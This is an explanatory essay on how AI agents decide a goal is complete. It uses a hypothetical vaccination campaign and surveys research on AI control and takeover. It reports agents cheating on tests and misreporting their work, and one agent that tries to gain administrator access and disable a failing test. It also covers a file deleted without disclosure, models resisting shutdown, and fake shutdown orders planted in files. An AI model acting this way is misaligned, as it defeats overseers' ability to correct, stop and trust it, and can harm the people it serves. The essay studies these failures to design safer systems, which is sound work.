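Suppose latency starts at 180 ms. The goal is incomplete if the agent only gets latency down to 135 ms, or if it reaches 110 ms but a correctness test fails. If the benchmark won't run, the agent has to report the problem instead of declaring success. The goal is complete at 118 ms with every test passing, and a further cut to 90 ms wouldn't make it any more complete.

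Before Codex marks a goal complete, it must compare the objective with concrete evidence such as changed files, test results and logs. The model that did the work makes this check, and it can open files to do so. Claude Code instead uses a fresh model, which sees less but isn't judging its own decisions.

A Codex goal can also have a budget. When the budget runs out, the agent stops substantive work, summarises its progress and identifies the next useful step. The goal's status is then "budget-limited" rather than "complete", so an agent can't complete a task just by using up its budget.

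The 120 ms limit also needs a rule for chance variation. Suppose the true p95 latency is 125 ms and measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 ms. About 16% of runs will measure below 120 ms by chance. An agent that reruns the benchmark after each useless edit has an 82% chance of at least one pass in ten runs. If the goal requires three passes in a row, the chance that any given three runs all pass is about 0.4%. OpenAI advises users to state in the goal how the agent should treat an unreliable benchmark.

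### A vaccination goal in the same form

Suppose D spreads from person to person and a licensed two-dose vaccine exists. A goal with the same six parts might read:

> Give both doses to at least 95% of eligible people in every district of P, and reach 36 months without a confirmed local case. Verify coverage with the vaccination register and an independent household survey, and verify cases with the reference laboratory. Do not vaccinate anyone without informed consent, keep serious reactions below one per 100,000 doses, and do not reduce testing for D. Use only the licensed vaccine, the public clinics and the agreed $40 million. Each month, record coverage by district, the methods used and the next district to visit. If supplies run out, or refusals make 95% coverage impossible in any district, stop and report what would allow progress.

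This looks as precise as the latency goal, but much of it has no test to run:

| Part of the goal | What someone can check at once | What has no test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Doses on the register | How many people live in each district, and whether they really received those doses |
| No local cases | Laboratory results so far | The months still to come, and infections that nobody reports |
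| Consent | Whether a signed form exists | Whether the person understood the risks and felt free to refuse |
| Serious reactions | Reports from clinics | Reactions that appear years later or that nobody links to the vaccine |
| Boundaries | Payments from the campaign's account | Costs that fall on other services |
| Iteration policy | Whether the monthly record exists | Whether the next district was a sensible choice |
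| Blocked stop condition | Vaccine stocks and recorded refusals | Whether more persuasion would help, and when it becomes pressure |

A household survey can reduce the uncertainty about coverage, but it takes weeks. A coding agent can run its tests a hundred times a day and undo an edit that fails, whereas the system in P might get one reading a month and can't take back a dose.

An evaluator like Claude Code's would see only the register and whatever else the system chose to report. The leprosy target showed that a register can improve a lot without the disease becoming rarer. The evaluator for D therefore needs its own access to P, so it should be a health authority that commissions the survey itself instead of relying on the system's summary.

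Some parts of the goal could require a graded report where no pass or fail is possible. In an OpenAI example, the goal was to reproduce the results of a finance paper. Codex rebuilt the paper's pricing methods and matched a reference price, but the paper didn't provide the random seeds or training data needed for an exact repeat. The goal called for a report that separated exact results from approximate and blocked ones, so Codex could finish without overclaiming. Similarly, a report on P could label each district's coverage "confirmed by survey", "estimated from the register" or "unknown", and leave the health authority to decide whether that was enough. Osmani advises against using a loop when nobody can define "done". Osmani's example is the goal "keep going until this UI design is good", and "make P healthy" would have the same problem.

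### Working past the finish and stopping short

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two opposite failures: a "termination miss", in which an agent keeps acting after producing its final answer, and "premature termination", in which it stops before meeting the required conditions.

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long coding agents keep working after they have repaired a fault in real software. The researchers saved each agent's patch (its changes to the code) after every step and later ran the official tests, which the agents never saw, on each version. The table gives medians for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks.

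| Model | Step at which the first correct patch appeared | Further steps in successful runs | Share of the run that came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Agents spent about half or more of these extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and much of the rest looking through files. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

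This resembles Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, but much of the checking was reasonable because the agents couldn't know that their patch was correct. Among runs that eventually found a correct patch, the first edit was already correct in 38–82%, depending on the model and the tasks, so an agent that always stopped after its first edit would have submitted many wrong patches. The shares in the table are the most that perfect timing could save, and a real stopping rule would save less. A system in P also couldn't know that it had finished on the day the last patient recovered, because nobody would know yet that this was the last patient.

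A looser criterion doesn't necessarily make an agent do less. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models chose the settings for physics simulations, where finer settings take more computing time. They often chose settings far finer than the task needed, and their average efficiency was lower on tasks that required less accuracy. In other runs, a model stopped as soon as the calculation converged, ignoring warning signs such as suspiciously little computing time. Experts who read the models' reasoning concluded that the models were poor at judging when a result was good enough.

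*HarnessBank* (2026), a study of automatic improvements to the software around a model, found two recurring faults, one of which was that agents finished too early or without verifying their work. Requiring the agent to check its work before submitting an answer fixed this fault. But checking also took up many of the extra steps that Cim and colleagues counted, so a designer has to decide whether stopping too early or too late is worse. For D, stopping too early could let an epidemic restart, which justifies many extra tests.

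### Tasks that no agent can finish

An agent may also be unable to finish its task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults into the agents' working environment. Some faults cleared after a retry, while others needed outside help. They tested eight models over 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair code in a folder that it had no permission to change. By the fifth step it had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could help. It went on to retry the edit, attempt to gain administrator access and disable the failing test, and it stopped only when it ran out of steps.

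Where a fault needed outside help, agents collected sufficient evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average. All of them could already end a run by reporting that their work was unverified. The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it:

| Faults that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
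|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up their steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing a password | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The effect varied by model. Kimi K2.5 used up its steps far less often, but the smaller Qwen3-Coder rarely used the tool. A monitor that reminded Qwen3-Coder of the evidence it had collected raised its handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5% on a separate set of tasks. The tool also led agents to give up too early in some cases. In ten runs, an agent handed over an empty patch when the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. About a quarter of the handover reports lacked information the recipient needed, usually about what the agent had already done.

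These results support Claude Code's "impossible" verdict and the blocked stop condition in Codex. They also suggest that the vaccination goal should require the system to make a minimum effort before giving up on a district, and to give a full account of its work when it does. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to training that rewards completion, and connect that persistence with incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

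### Cheating to meet the criterion

An agent that can't meet a criterion honestly may still be able to make the test pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. As a simple illustration, suppose the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The agents' instructions were to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

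GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger repair tasks when the researchers changed one expected answer, and on 54% when they added a test that contradicted another. It cheated on 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned a special answer for it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

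The researchers tried several remedies:

- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on puzzles with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger tasks.
- Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.
- Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their performance on ordinary tasks. It prevented edits to the tests but not special answers.
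- Letting agents flag a task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating on the larger tasks from 54% to 9%. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

A vaccination target can be impossible in the same way. If 8% of people in a district refuse the vaccine, no system that respects their refusal can reach 95%. A system could still appear to reach 95% by removing those people from the list of eligible residents or recording doses that nobody gave. The blocked stop condition lets the system stop without falsifying its results. The health authority should also keep the list itself, so that the system can't edit it.

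Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports this rate averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of the 20 models, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so even models from one company can differ greatly.

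Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This freed up the space, so the agent would have passed a check of the outcome alone. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts it as cheating when a model leaves the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. By that definition, a designer has to state the scope before anyone can judge whether a system kept to it.

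Even the lowest rate matters in a large campaign. If the work in P consists of 500 separate tasks and the system cheats on each with a probability of 0.8%, it would cheat on four of them on average, and the chance that it never cheats would be under 2%. The true rate in P could be higher or lower, since none of the scenarios involved running a vaccination campaign.

### Losing track of a target

Some goals, such as those defined by a homeostatic utility function, require an agent to hold a quantity steady. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could do this over 100 steps, with ten runs per model.

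At each step, the model chose how much to add to a level that also rose and fell at random. It gained one point for each unit it added. If the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance. It saw the current level, its scores and the full history, so it had enough information to notice a mistake.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control. When they had two independent levels, both sometimes handled the task well for many steps and then pushed one level far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its additions until the level was almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. At the end it was adding as many as 325 units in a step, which earned 325 points but brought a penalty of about 110,000.

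The scoring gave the models no reason to do this, because the correct choice would also have scored best. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or defaulted to assuming that more is better. They report examples of the failure but no overall rate, and they didn't test larger models. Still, the result shows why a short trial isn't enough. A system that held testing in P at 10,000 a month for its first year could drift later, particularly if it also had to manage several other quantities.

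### Telling an agent to stop before it has finished

People may need to stop a system before it meets its criterion. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published experiments on how models respond to being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the version by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a short list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and continued in 88–95% of runs.

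The task was small and finite, so a satiable goal doesn't guarantee that a model will accept interruption. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation, which is that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them. The researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

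| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with shutdown after the task is complete | 100% |

The researchers counted any action other than compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93%. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot later repeated part of the work with o4-mini. The model bypassed shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

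Palisade's clarified instructions didn't remove all resistance, and Google DeepMind found them less effective than its own, so the behaviour evidently depends heavily on wording. A commenter on DeepMind's report argues that this misses the main worry. The models may still reason that shutdown would stop them from finishing, and comply only because a clear instruction currently outweighs that concern. The commenter adds that developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful act that would help with a task. Someone replied that the goal of finishing this particular task is enough to explain the results, without any general drive to survive.

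Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no serious harm and that most of the thirteen models caused little trouble, so it is weak evidence about catastrophes. The most useful finding for a completion criterion is that all three models DeepMind tested complied with an order to stop every time once they had finished the task. Finishing seems to remove the reason to resist, but the criterion should include a rule that an order to stop overrides it while the task is unfinished.

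Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a broader test on seven newer models. They inserted shutdown messages into records of real and benchmark programming work, and gave the models a way to verify that each message came from an authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on where the tasks came from. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

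Some models kept working even after verifying the order to shut down. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because it had finished its repair but not yet submitted it. In the trials based on repair tasks, 14.4% of the non-compliant responses included a claim that the work was nearly finished. During a long campaign against a disease, a system would be nearly finished many times, for example in the last month of a waiting period.

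Verification mattered both for obeying genuine shutdown orders and for rejecting fake ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with every shutdown message on Terminal-Bench 2 when it could verify them, but failed to comply with 23% when it could not. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine orders, also obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen obeyed no fake orders, but it also ignored many genuine ones. The system in P should therefore accept orders to stop only through a channel that it can verify. Otherwise, anyone able to plant a message in a clinic's records could halt the campaign.

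One of the messages said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and told it to stop. Without verification, this message produced more non-compliance than any other. Kimi treated the limit as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

This counts against leaving an agent to enforce its own limits. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that operating systems impose limits on ordinary programs from outside, and that a program is terminated without having any part in the decision. Codex's budget is closer to this arrangement because the system controls the change to "budget-limited" status, whereas a turn limit in Claude Code depends on the evaluator's judgement. The health authority could enforce the $40 million limit by having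 the bank refuse any payment above it. But an abrupt cut-off is riskier in P than in a coding session, because thousands of people might have received only their first dose.

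## What the system does once the goal is met

Suppose the health authority confirms that D is gone from P and that the system has kept to every limit in its order. The task is then over. The completion criterion determines only when the task ends, so what the system does afterward depends on its other goals.

### One insatiable preference is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that a single insatiable preference is enough to keep an AI wanting more, no matter how many of its other preferences are satisfied.

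For example, suppose training has left the system in P with a slight liking for medical data, so that its utility is

$$U = g + 0.001\,k,$$

where $g$ is 1 if D has gone and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of patient records the system holds, in thousands. Curing D is worth as much as a million records, so the system probably gives D priority at first. Once D has gone, $g$ can't rise any further, and the only way to increase $U$ is to collect records. The tiny weight of 0.001 no longer holds the system back, because nothing competes with it.

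Yudkowsky and Soares describe two other ways for an AI to remain unsatisfied. It may never be certain that it has achieved a goal, like the broomstick that can't be certain its cauldron is full, or it may have the goal of defending something until the end of time. They add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard to satisfy. If a system has 20 preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

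People could end up in a position like that of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people try to protect them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. Similarly, an AI that had cured disease D in population P might have no aim of harming the residents but still have a use for their electricity.

By this argument, the system would always have something to gain, but the gain could be very small. Suppose its preference for data levelled off, so that all the records in the world could add only 0.001 to $U$. A small penalty for acting without permission would then outweigh anything the system could gain, as with seizing a hospital for a last 0.1% chance of success. A designer who can't rule out leftover preferences can still make the system safer by ensuring that those preferences level off and that the system has other values to weigh against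 them.

### Guarding a finished result

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, even a superintelligence that cared only about painting one car red could find more to do after finishing. It could keep making sure that the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

The AI has a reason to build the defences only if its goal is to keep the car red (a maintenance goal). "Paint this car red" could equally mean painting it once (an achievement goal), and the person giving the order may never have thought about the difference.

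The same ambiguity in "cure D" would matter much more. A system with the goal of keeping P free of D could test every traveller, close the borders, or seize any laboratory that might hold a sample. How much it would gain depends on how far into the future its goal extends. Suppose D has a 1% chance of returning in any year, and strict measures like these would cut this to 0.01%.

| Years the system cares about | Chance that D stays away without guarding | Chance with strict guarding | Gain, in percentage points |
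|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% | 62 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% | 90 |

A system that cares about the next thousand years gains more than nine times as much from closed borders as one that cares about the next ten. It also has a reason to protect itself, since switching it off would raise the yearly risk to 1% again. The models that let Google DeepMind shut them down after finishing their task had only solved some maths problems, which would stay solved after the shutdown, whereas shutting down a system that guards P would put P at risk. This is a good reason for the reopening clause to leave monitoring to the health service and to expire after ten years.

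Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, use the word "entrenchment" for an AI's extreme efforts to make sure of a goal it has probably already reached. They think a goal with a date may not lead to entrenchment, but point out that an AI could be uncertain what time it is. If the system in P has until noon on 1 January 2030 and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its clock is fast, it still has a slight reason to keep working after its clock shows noon. Someone other than the system should therefore keep the time and end its access.

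### Stated goals and trained motives

So far we have assumed that the system pursues what its utility function rewards. But developers don't write utility functions into language models. They train a model on many tasks, reward the results they like, and hope it learns the goal they intended. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, developers train an AI to make a thousand paperclips, but it learns to make as many as possible. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

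Suppose developers train a system on hundreds of simulated disease campaigns, and each simulation ends when the disease has gone. Several motives would earn the same rewards:

| Motive the system might acquire | What it would do after D had gone |
|---|---|
| Carry out the order | Report the result and wait |
| Keep cases of D at zero | Guard P |
| Reduce illness | Start on another disease without asking |
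| Get high marks from reviewers | Look for more reviewers to impress |

The developers couldn't tell these systems apart by their results because every simulation stopped before the differences appeared. They would learn more if they continued some simulations for years after the disease had gone and rewarded systems that stopped intervening.

The reward can also be wrong. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that was supposed to learn to pick up a simulated ball, but instead learned to put its hand in front of the ball so that the people judging it thought it was holding it. A system in P trained on reviewers' judgements might similarly learn to make D look cured.

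Current models show signs of motives that weren't in their instructions. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, some agents put unfinished work ahead of an order they had verified. Stating the criterion more carefully would not remove such a motive.

### Can training make a system robustly lazy?

People are often safe to be around because they can't be bothered to do anything drastic. Developers might try to train the same quality into an AI, so that it does enough and then stops. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that this laziness would not survive as the AI became more capable and reflected on its aims. They give several reasons:

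- Companies make more money from AIs that persist with difficult problems, so they have little reason to train lazy ones.
- Lazy people are not necessarily easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie made it easy. A more capable AI can change more of the world with the same small effort.
- A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a harder-working one. In a shorter piece, *Can we just make it lazy?*, they connect this with the instability of satisficers, which Armstrong also described.
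- Pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way for a planner to work than pushing it a little, not building anything that pushes harder, and not trying too hard to push by exactly the right amount.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the last reason. They expect that penalising an AI in training whenever it tried too hard would produce only a "surface patch", which would be gone by the time the AI could cure cancer.

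Customers want an agent that works hard on a difficult problem, but they also pay for the steps it takes after solving it, which Cim and colleagues found could make up half the run. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to train agents to recognise when they have finished. They have less reason to train an agent to accept a 95% chance of success when it could reach 99%.

Goldstein and Robinson offer a partial answer to the worry about harder-working servants. An AI that builds another AI has the same problem as a human developer, because the new system might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an unwanted way. This gives the AI a reason to make the new system safe, but the reason is only as strong as the weight its goals give to what might go wrong. A lazy system whose only goal was to eliminate D might have no reason to prevent its servant from taking over the hospitals.

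#### A ceiling that might survive reflection

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) challenges the idea that restraint must be complicated or unstable. It proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, ideally with a utility function such as

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. The first $100 adds 0.63 to its utility and the second adds 0.23, and no amount of money can raise the total above 1. Such an AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe, so people could pay it very little not to rebel.

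This choice seems foolish to most people, but the AI would have no obvious reason to reconsider it. Its preferences are consistent, so nobody could exploit it through a series of trades that each looked good to it. Some cautious agents accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse if they expect to face it many times, but this one would not. Forethought also considers the function only slightly more complicated than one that values every dollar equally, although it admits that nobody can easily predict which kind of AI would be simpler for a training process to produce.

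This is a good reply to the claim that no restrained preference could be stable. But the AI it describes would still take any extra dollar that came without risk, and it might pursue D as hard as ever, because the ceiling applies only to its own wealth. Forethought also accepts that an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of success might still rebel.

#### How far trained dispositions carry over

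Experiments can partly settle whether training gives a model a lasting disposition or only a superficial change. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to give four language models the risk aversion that Forethought recommends. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as an agent that prefers modest, reliable pay to a gamble on getting far more. They then trained each model, without the description, to respond like a copy of itself that had the description in its instructions.

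The researchers trained the models on open-ended situations and left out menus of gambles with numerical probabilities. They then tested the models on such menus, and on decisions that were embedded in a larger task, made through a software tool, or described in words such as "likely". They compared the results with those of models trained directly on the menus.

The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in unfamiliar kinds of decision 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for the versions trained on menus. For the two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better. One character-trained Gemma model was also too cautious in every test of its degree of risk aversion. All four models developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

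Research on other dispositions is just as mixed. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced its misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits, much as a surface patch would. Training on documents about the principles the model should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, improved its behaviour more widely.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found a much smaller effect from documents of this general kind. Training a model on them between its initial training and later refinement affected its answers to questions closely related to the documents, but the effect disappeared on tests in which the model acted as an agent. However, OpenAI also found that rewarding a model for beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to undo it with hostile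 prompts or further training.

Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that some training changes only a model's surface behavior, but other training has had deeper effects than their argument suggests. None of these experiments tested whether a model would stop once its goal was met, and none can settle a prediction about far more capable systems. A designer could reasonably train the system in P to do so, but should not rely on that training alone to end the campaign.

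### Handing back control

A designer could also have the system hand its work to the health service when the authority presses a button. Goldstein and Robinson describe a design of this type that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, in which the AI has one utility function before someone presses the button and another afterwards. The difficulty is balancing the two functions.

Suppose the system expects a utility of 0.9 if it continues to guard P.

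| Utility if the authority presses the button | What the system has reason to do |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Prevent the authority from pressing it |
| 0.9 | Nothing either way |
| 1 | Get the authority to press it early, perhaps by exaggerating its own faults |

Soares and colleagues aimed for the middle row by adjusting the second utility function until the AI was indifferent. In this example, the designer would add 0.7 to the original 0.2. But if the system's prospects improved from 0.9 to 0.99, the designer would have to add 0.79 instead. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that developers could train a system to have preferences this exact.

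An indifferent system also has no reason to keep the button working, or to prepare the health service to take over. The designer should make this preparation part of the task. For example, the criterion might require that everyone given a first dose of vaccine has received the second, and that the health service has run the testing by itself for three months. The health service should decide when it is ready, because a system that gained from a quick handover might declare the service ready too soon.

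### Ending the episode

Another approach is to make the system care only about a short period. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It works as follows:

1. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only print text on a screen.
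2. The operator types replies and gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximise its total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps.
4. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for every step that remained.

The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then its rewards for the episode are fixed, so power outside the room can't increase them. It would have no reason to guard population P against disease D, because D's return wouldn't change those rewards.

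The agent also has no reason to finish early. If an episode has 100 steps and the agent gets a reward of 0.9 at each, it expects a total of 90. If the operator leaves after 40 steps, it gets only 36. The agent would therefore try to keep the operator in the room until the time limit, perhaps by withholding the best part of its answer.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the agent would probably become unambitious in this sense after enough episodes. The proof assumes that predicting events both inside and outside the room takes more memory than predicting only those inside. They need this assumption because the agent might otherwise suspect that its real reward was a number stored in the computer, which someone could alter after leaving the room. The agent favours explanations of the world that use little memory, so it should eventually reject this one. But it could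 be ambitious before then, and no real computer could run it, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times.

The agent also gains by being convincing, whether or not it is correct. A faulty drug for D would earn it full reward if the proposal fooled the operator. Cohen and colleagues suggest sending in a team for the next episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal. The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such threats would be weak because the operator could leave and do nothing, which would make them harmless.

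A sealed room is better suited to researching a treatment than to carrying out a campaign. Operators could bring in data on D and take out a proposal, but vaccinating a million people has to happen outside the room. A campaign lasting many years would also have to be either one very long episode or a series of short ones, with the agent ignoring any consequences after each episode ends.

### Making shutdown the goal

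Goldstein and Robinson suggest making shutdown an AI's only final goal. People would block the shutdown until the AI had done something useful. For D, the health authority could keep the shutdown code and enter it when independent tests showed that the system had met the criterion. The system would cure D only in order to be shut down.

Giving the system a goal of shutting itself down avoids entrenchment after success, because a system that has shut down can't check or guard its work. Shutdown is also easier to define than human flourishing. It could be defined, for example, as using less than a certain amount of computing. The goal can also act as a tripwire. If the shutdown code is in a digital safe and the system learns to break into safes, it will use this ability to switch itself off, and people will discover that it had become dangerous.

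The weakness is that the system has an incentive to end the task as early as it can. It could falsify the test results to get the authority to enter the code, or misbehave so badly that people switch it off in alarm. In P, it might threaten patients. False reports are a realistic risk. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs sometimes write accounts that convince reviewers they have achieved something when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

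Goldstein and Robinson propose responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. People would reduce the AI's computing power until it could do almost nothing, but stop just short of the full shutdown that is its goal. Honest work would be the faster way to reach that goal. Goldstein and Robinson regard any remaining failures as safe, since people can adjust the obstacles and start again. That is plausible for an AI that draws disturbing pictures to get switched off, but not for one that controls a vaccination campaign, where a single act of misbehaviour could kill people.

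Training could also produce a goal slightly different from the intended one. An AI might come to care about pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disable the shutdown mechanism so it could keep pressing the button. If it wanted to shut down as many times as possible, it would have a reason to make sure people kept restarting it. If it expected only a temporary shutdown, it might first set up defences to protect itself while it was off. An AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy them all.

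A shutdown-seeking system would also be indifferent to what happened after it shut down. It would have no reason to finish a patient's treatment once the authority had entered the code, so the criterion has to cover every patient still in treatment. Of the three designs, handing back control fits a campaign in P best, because other people have to continue the work anyway. The sealed room is better for finding the drug. Shutdown-seeking might be most useful for tests during development, as Goldstein and Robinson also suggest, because a failure there would do the least harm.

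### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

These designs try to control what the system wants once the goal is met. Redwood Research's 2026 proposal instead deals with other things the system has come to want, by satisfying the preferences that are easy to satisfy. For example, training might leave a system wanting a high score for each piece of work, whether or not the work is good. Developers could give it the high score every time, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

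The proposal compares such wants to hunger. Evolution made people care a great deal about food, and most would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. A person can feel hunger and still be good, and stable societies make sure that people can eat without stealing. A hungry dog may work harder while its trainer is watching, but it is less useful when the trainer can't see it or when there is a spilled bag of food nearby, and much of the system's work in P would be out of sight.

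#### Finding the right payment

AIs may not describe their wants accurately, so Redwood Research suggests offering them real choices:

1. Take a task of the kind the AI does in ordinary use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for when developers catch the AI misbehaving.
3. Choose a level of satisfaction, such as 99%.
4. Look for a cheap payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise. The payment can include a bonus for good work.
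5. Repeat this with other tasks, then make the payments in ordinary use whenever the AI appears to cooperate.

This doesn't work for every want. For example, an AI may want its developers to store it permanently, and they can't honestly offer that repeatedly, because they will either store it or not.

Redwood Research reports a small trial with Claude 4.6 Opus. The model could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it most wanted. It generally denied having hidden preferences for such things. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it denied wanting either option. A summary of its reasoning suggested that it considered such preferences shameful, so its denials may not have been honest. Two attempts are too few to show whether the method works, but they do show how hard it is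 to get a model to reveal what it wants, which is the first step.

#### When payment is not enough

Let the neutral outcome have a value of 0 and the AI's favourite cheap outcome a value of 1. The payment is then worth 0.99. If the AI thinks developers will keep their promise with probability $c$, cooperation is worth $0.99c$. Suppose it could also seize control, with a chance $p$ of success, and that this would give it the cheap outcome plus something worth $A$ that no cheap payment could provide. It would prefer to rebel when

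$$p > \frac{0.99\,c}{1 + A}.$$

| Situation | Chance of success above which the AI would rebel |
|---|---|
| All its wants are cheap and it trusts the developers completely | 99% |
| All its wants are cheap but it thinks there is a 60% chance of payment | 59% |
| It trusts the developers completely but has an ambitious motive worth four times as much as its cheap ones | 20% |

The last row shows what happens when an ambitious motive remains after the AI's easily satisfied wants are met. Meeting those wants could even make matters worse by leaving the AI free to concentrate on the ambitious one. Redwood Research makes the same point about feeding people who are fundamentally opposed to a government, who then have more time to organise a rebellion.

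The AI acts on its own estimate of $p$, so overconfidence is dangerous too. An AI that believed its chance of success was 99.5% when it was really 50% would rebel even in the first situation. The offers in step 4 might not reveal this overconfidence, because the developers state the odds of a lottery, but the AI has to estimate its own chance of taking control. A powerful enough AI could also be right to think it would succeed, so Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely.

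It is difficult for an AI to trust developers because they have so much control over what it believes. An AI that remembers receiving every past payment may suspect that developers planted the memory. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments.

The proposal's other drawback is reduced effort. An AI may keep working after its code has failed a test for the tenth time because it wants a high score, and an AI that is sure of the score may give up. More training might restore the effort, but it might also make the AI harder to satisfy. Redwood Research suspects there may be a basic trade-off between safety and effort, in which case developers of a satisfied AI would face some of the same difficulties as developers of a lazy one. But an AI that no longer worries about its score may do better work where nobody can check it, if it also wants to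 help.

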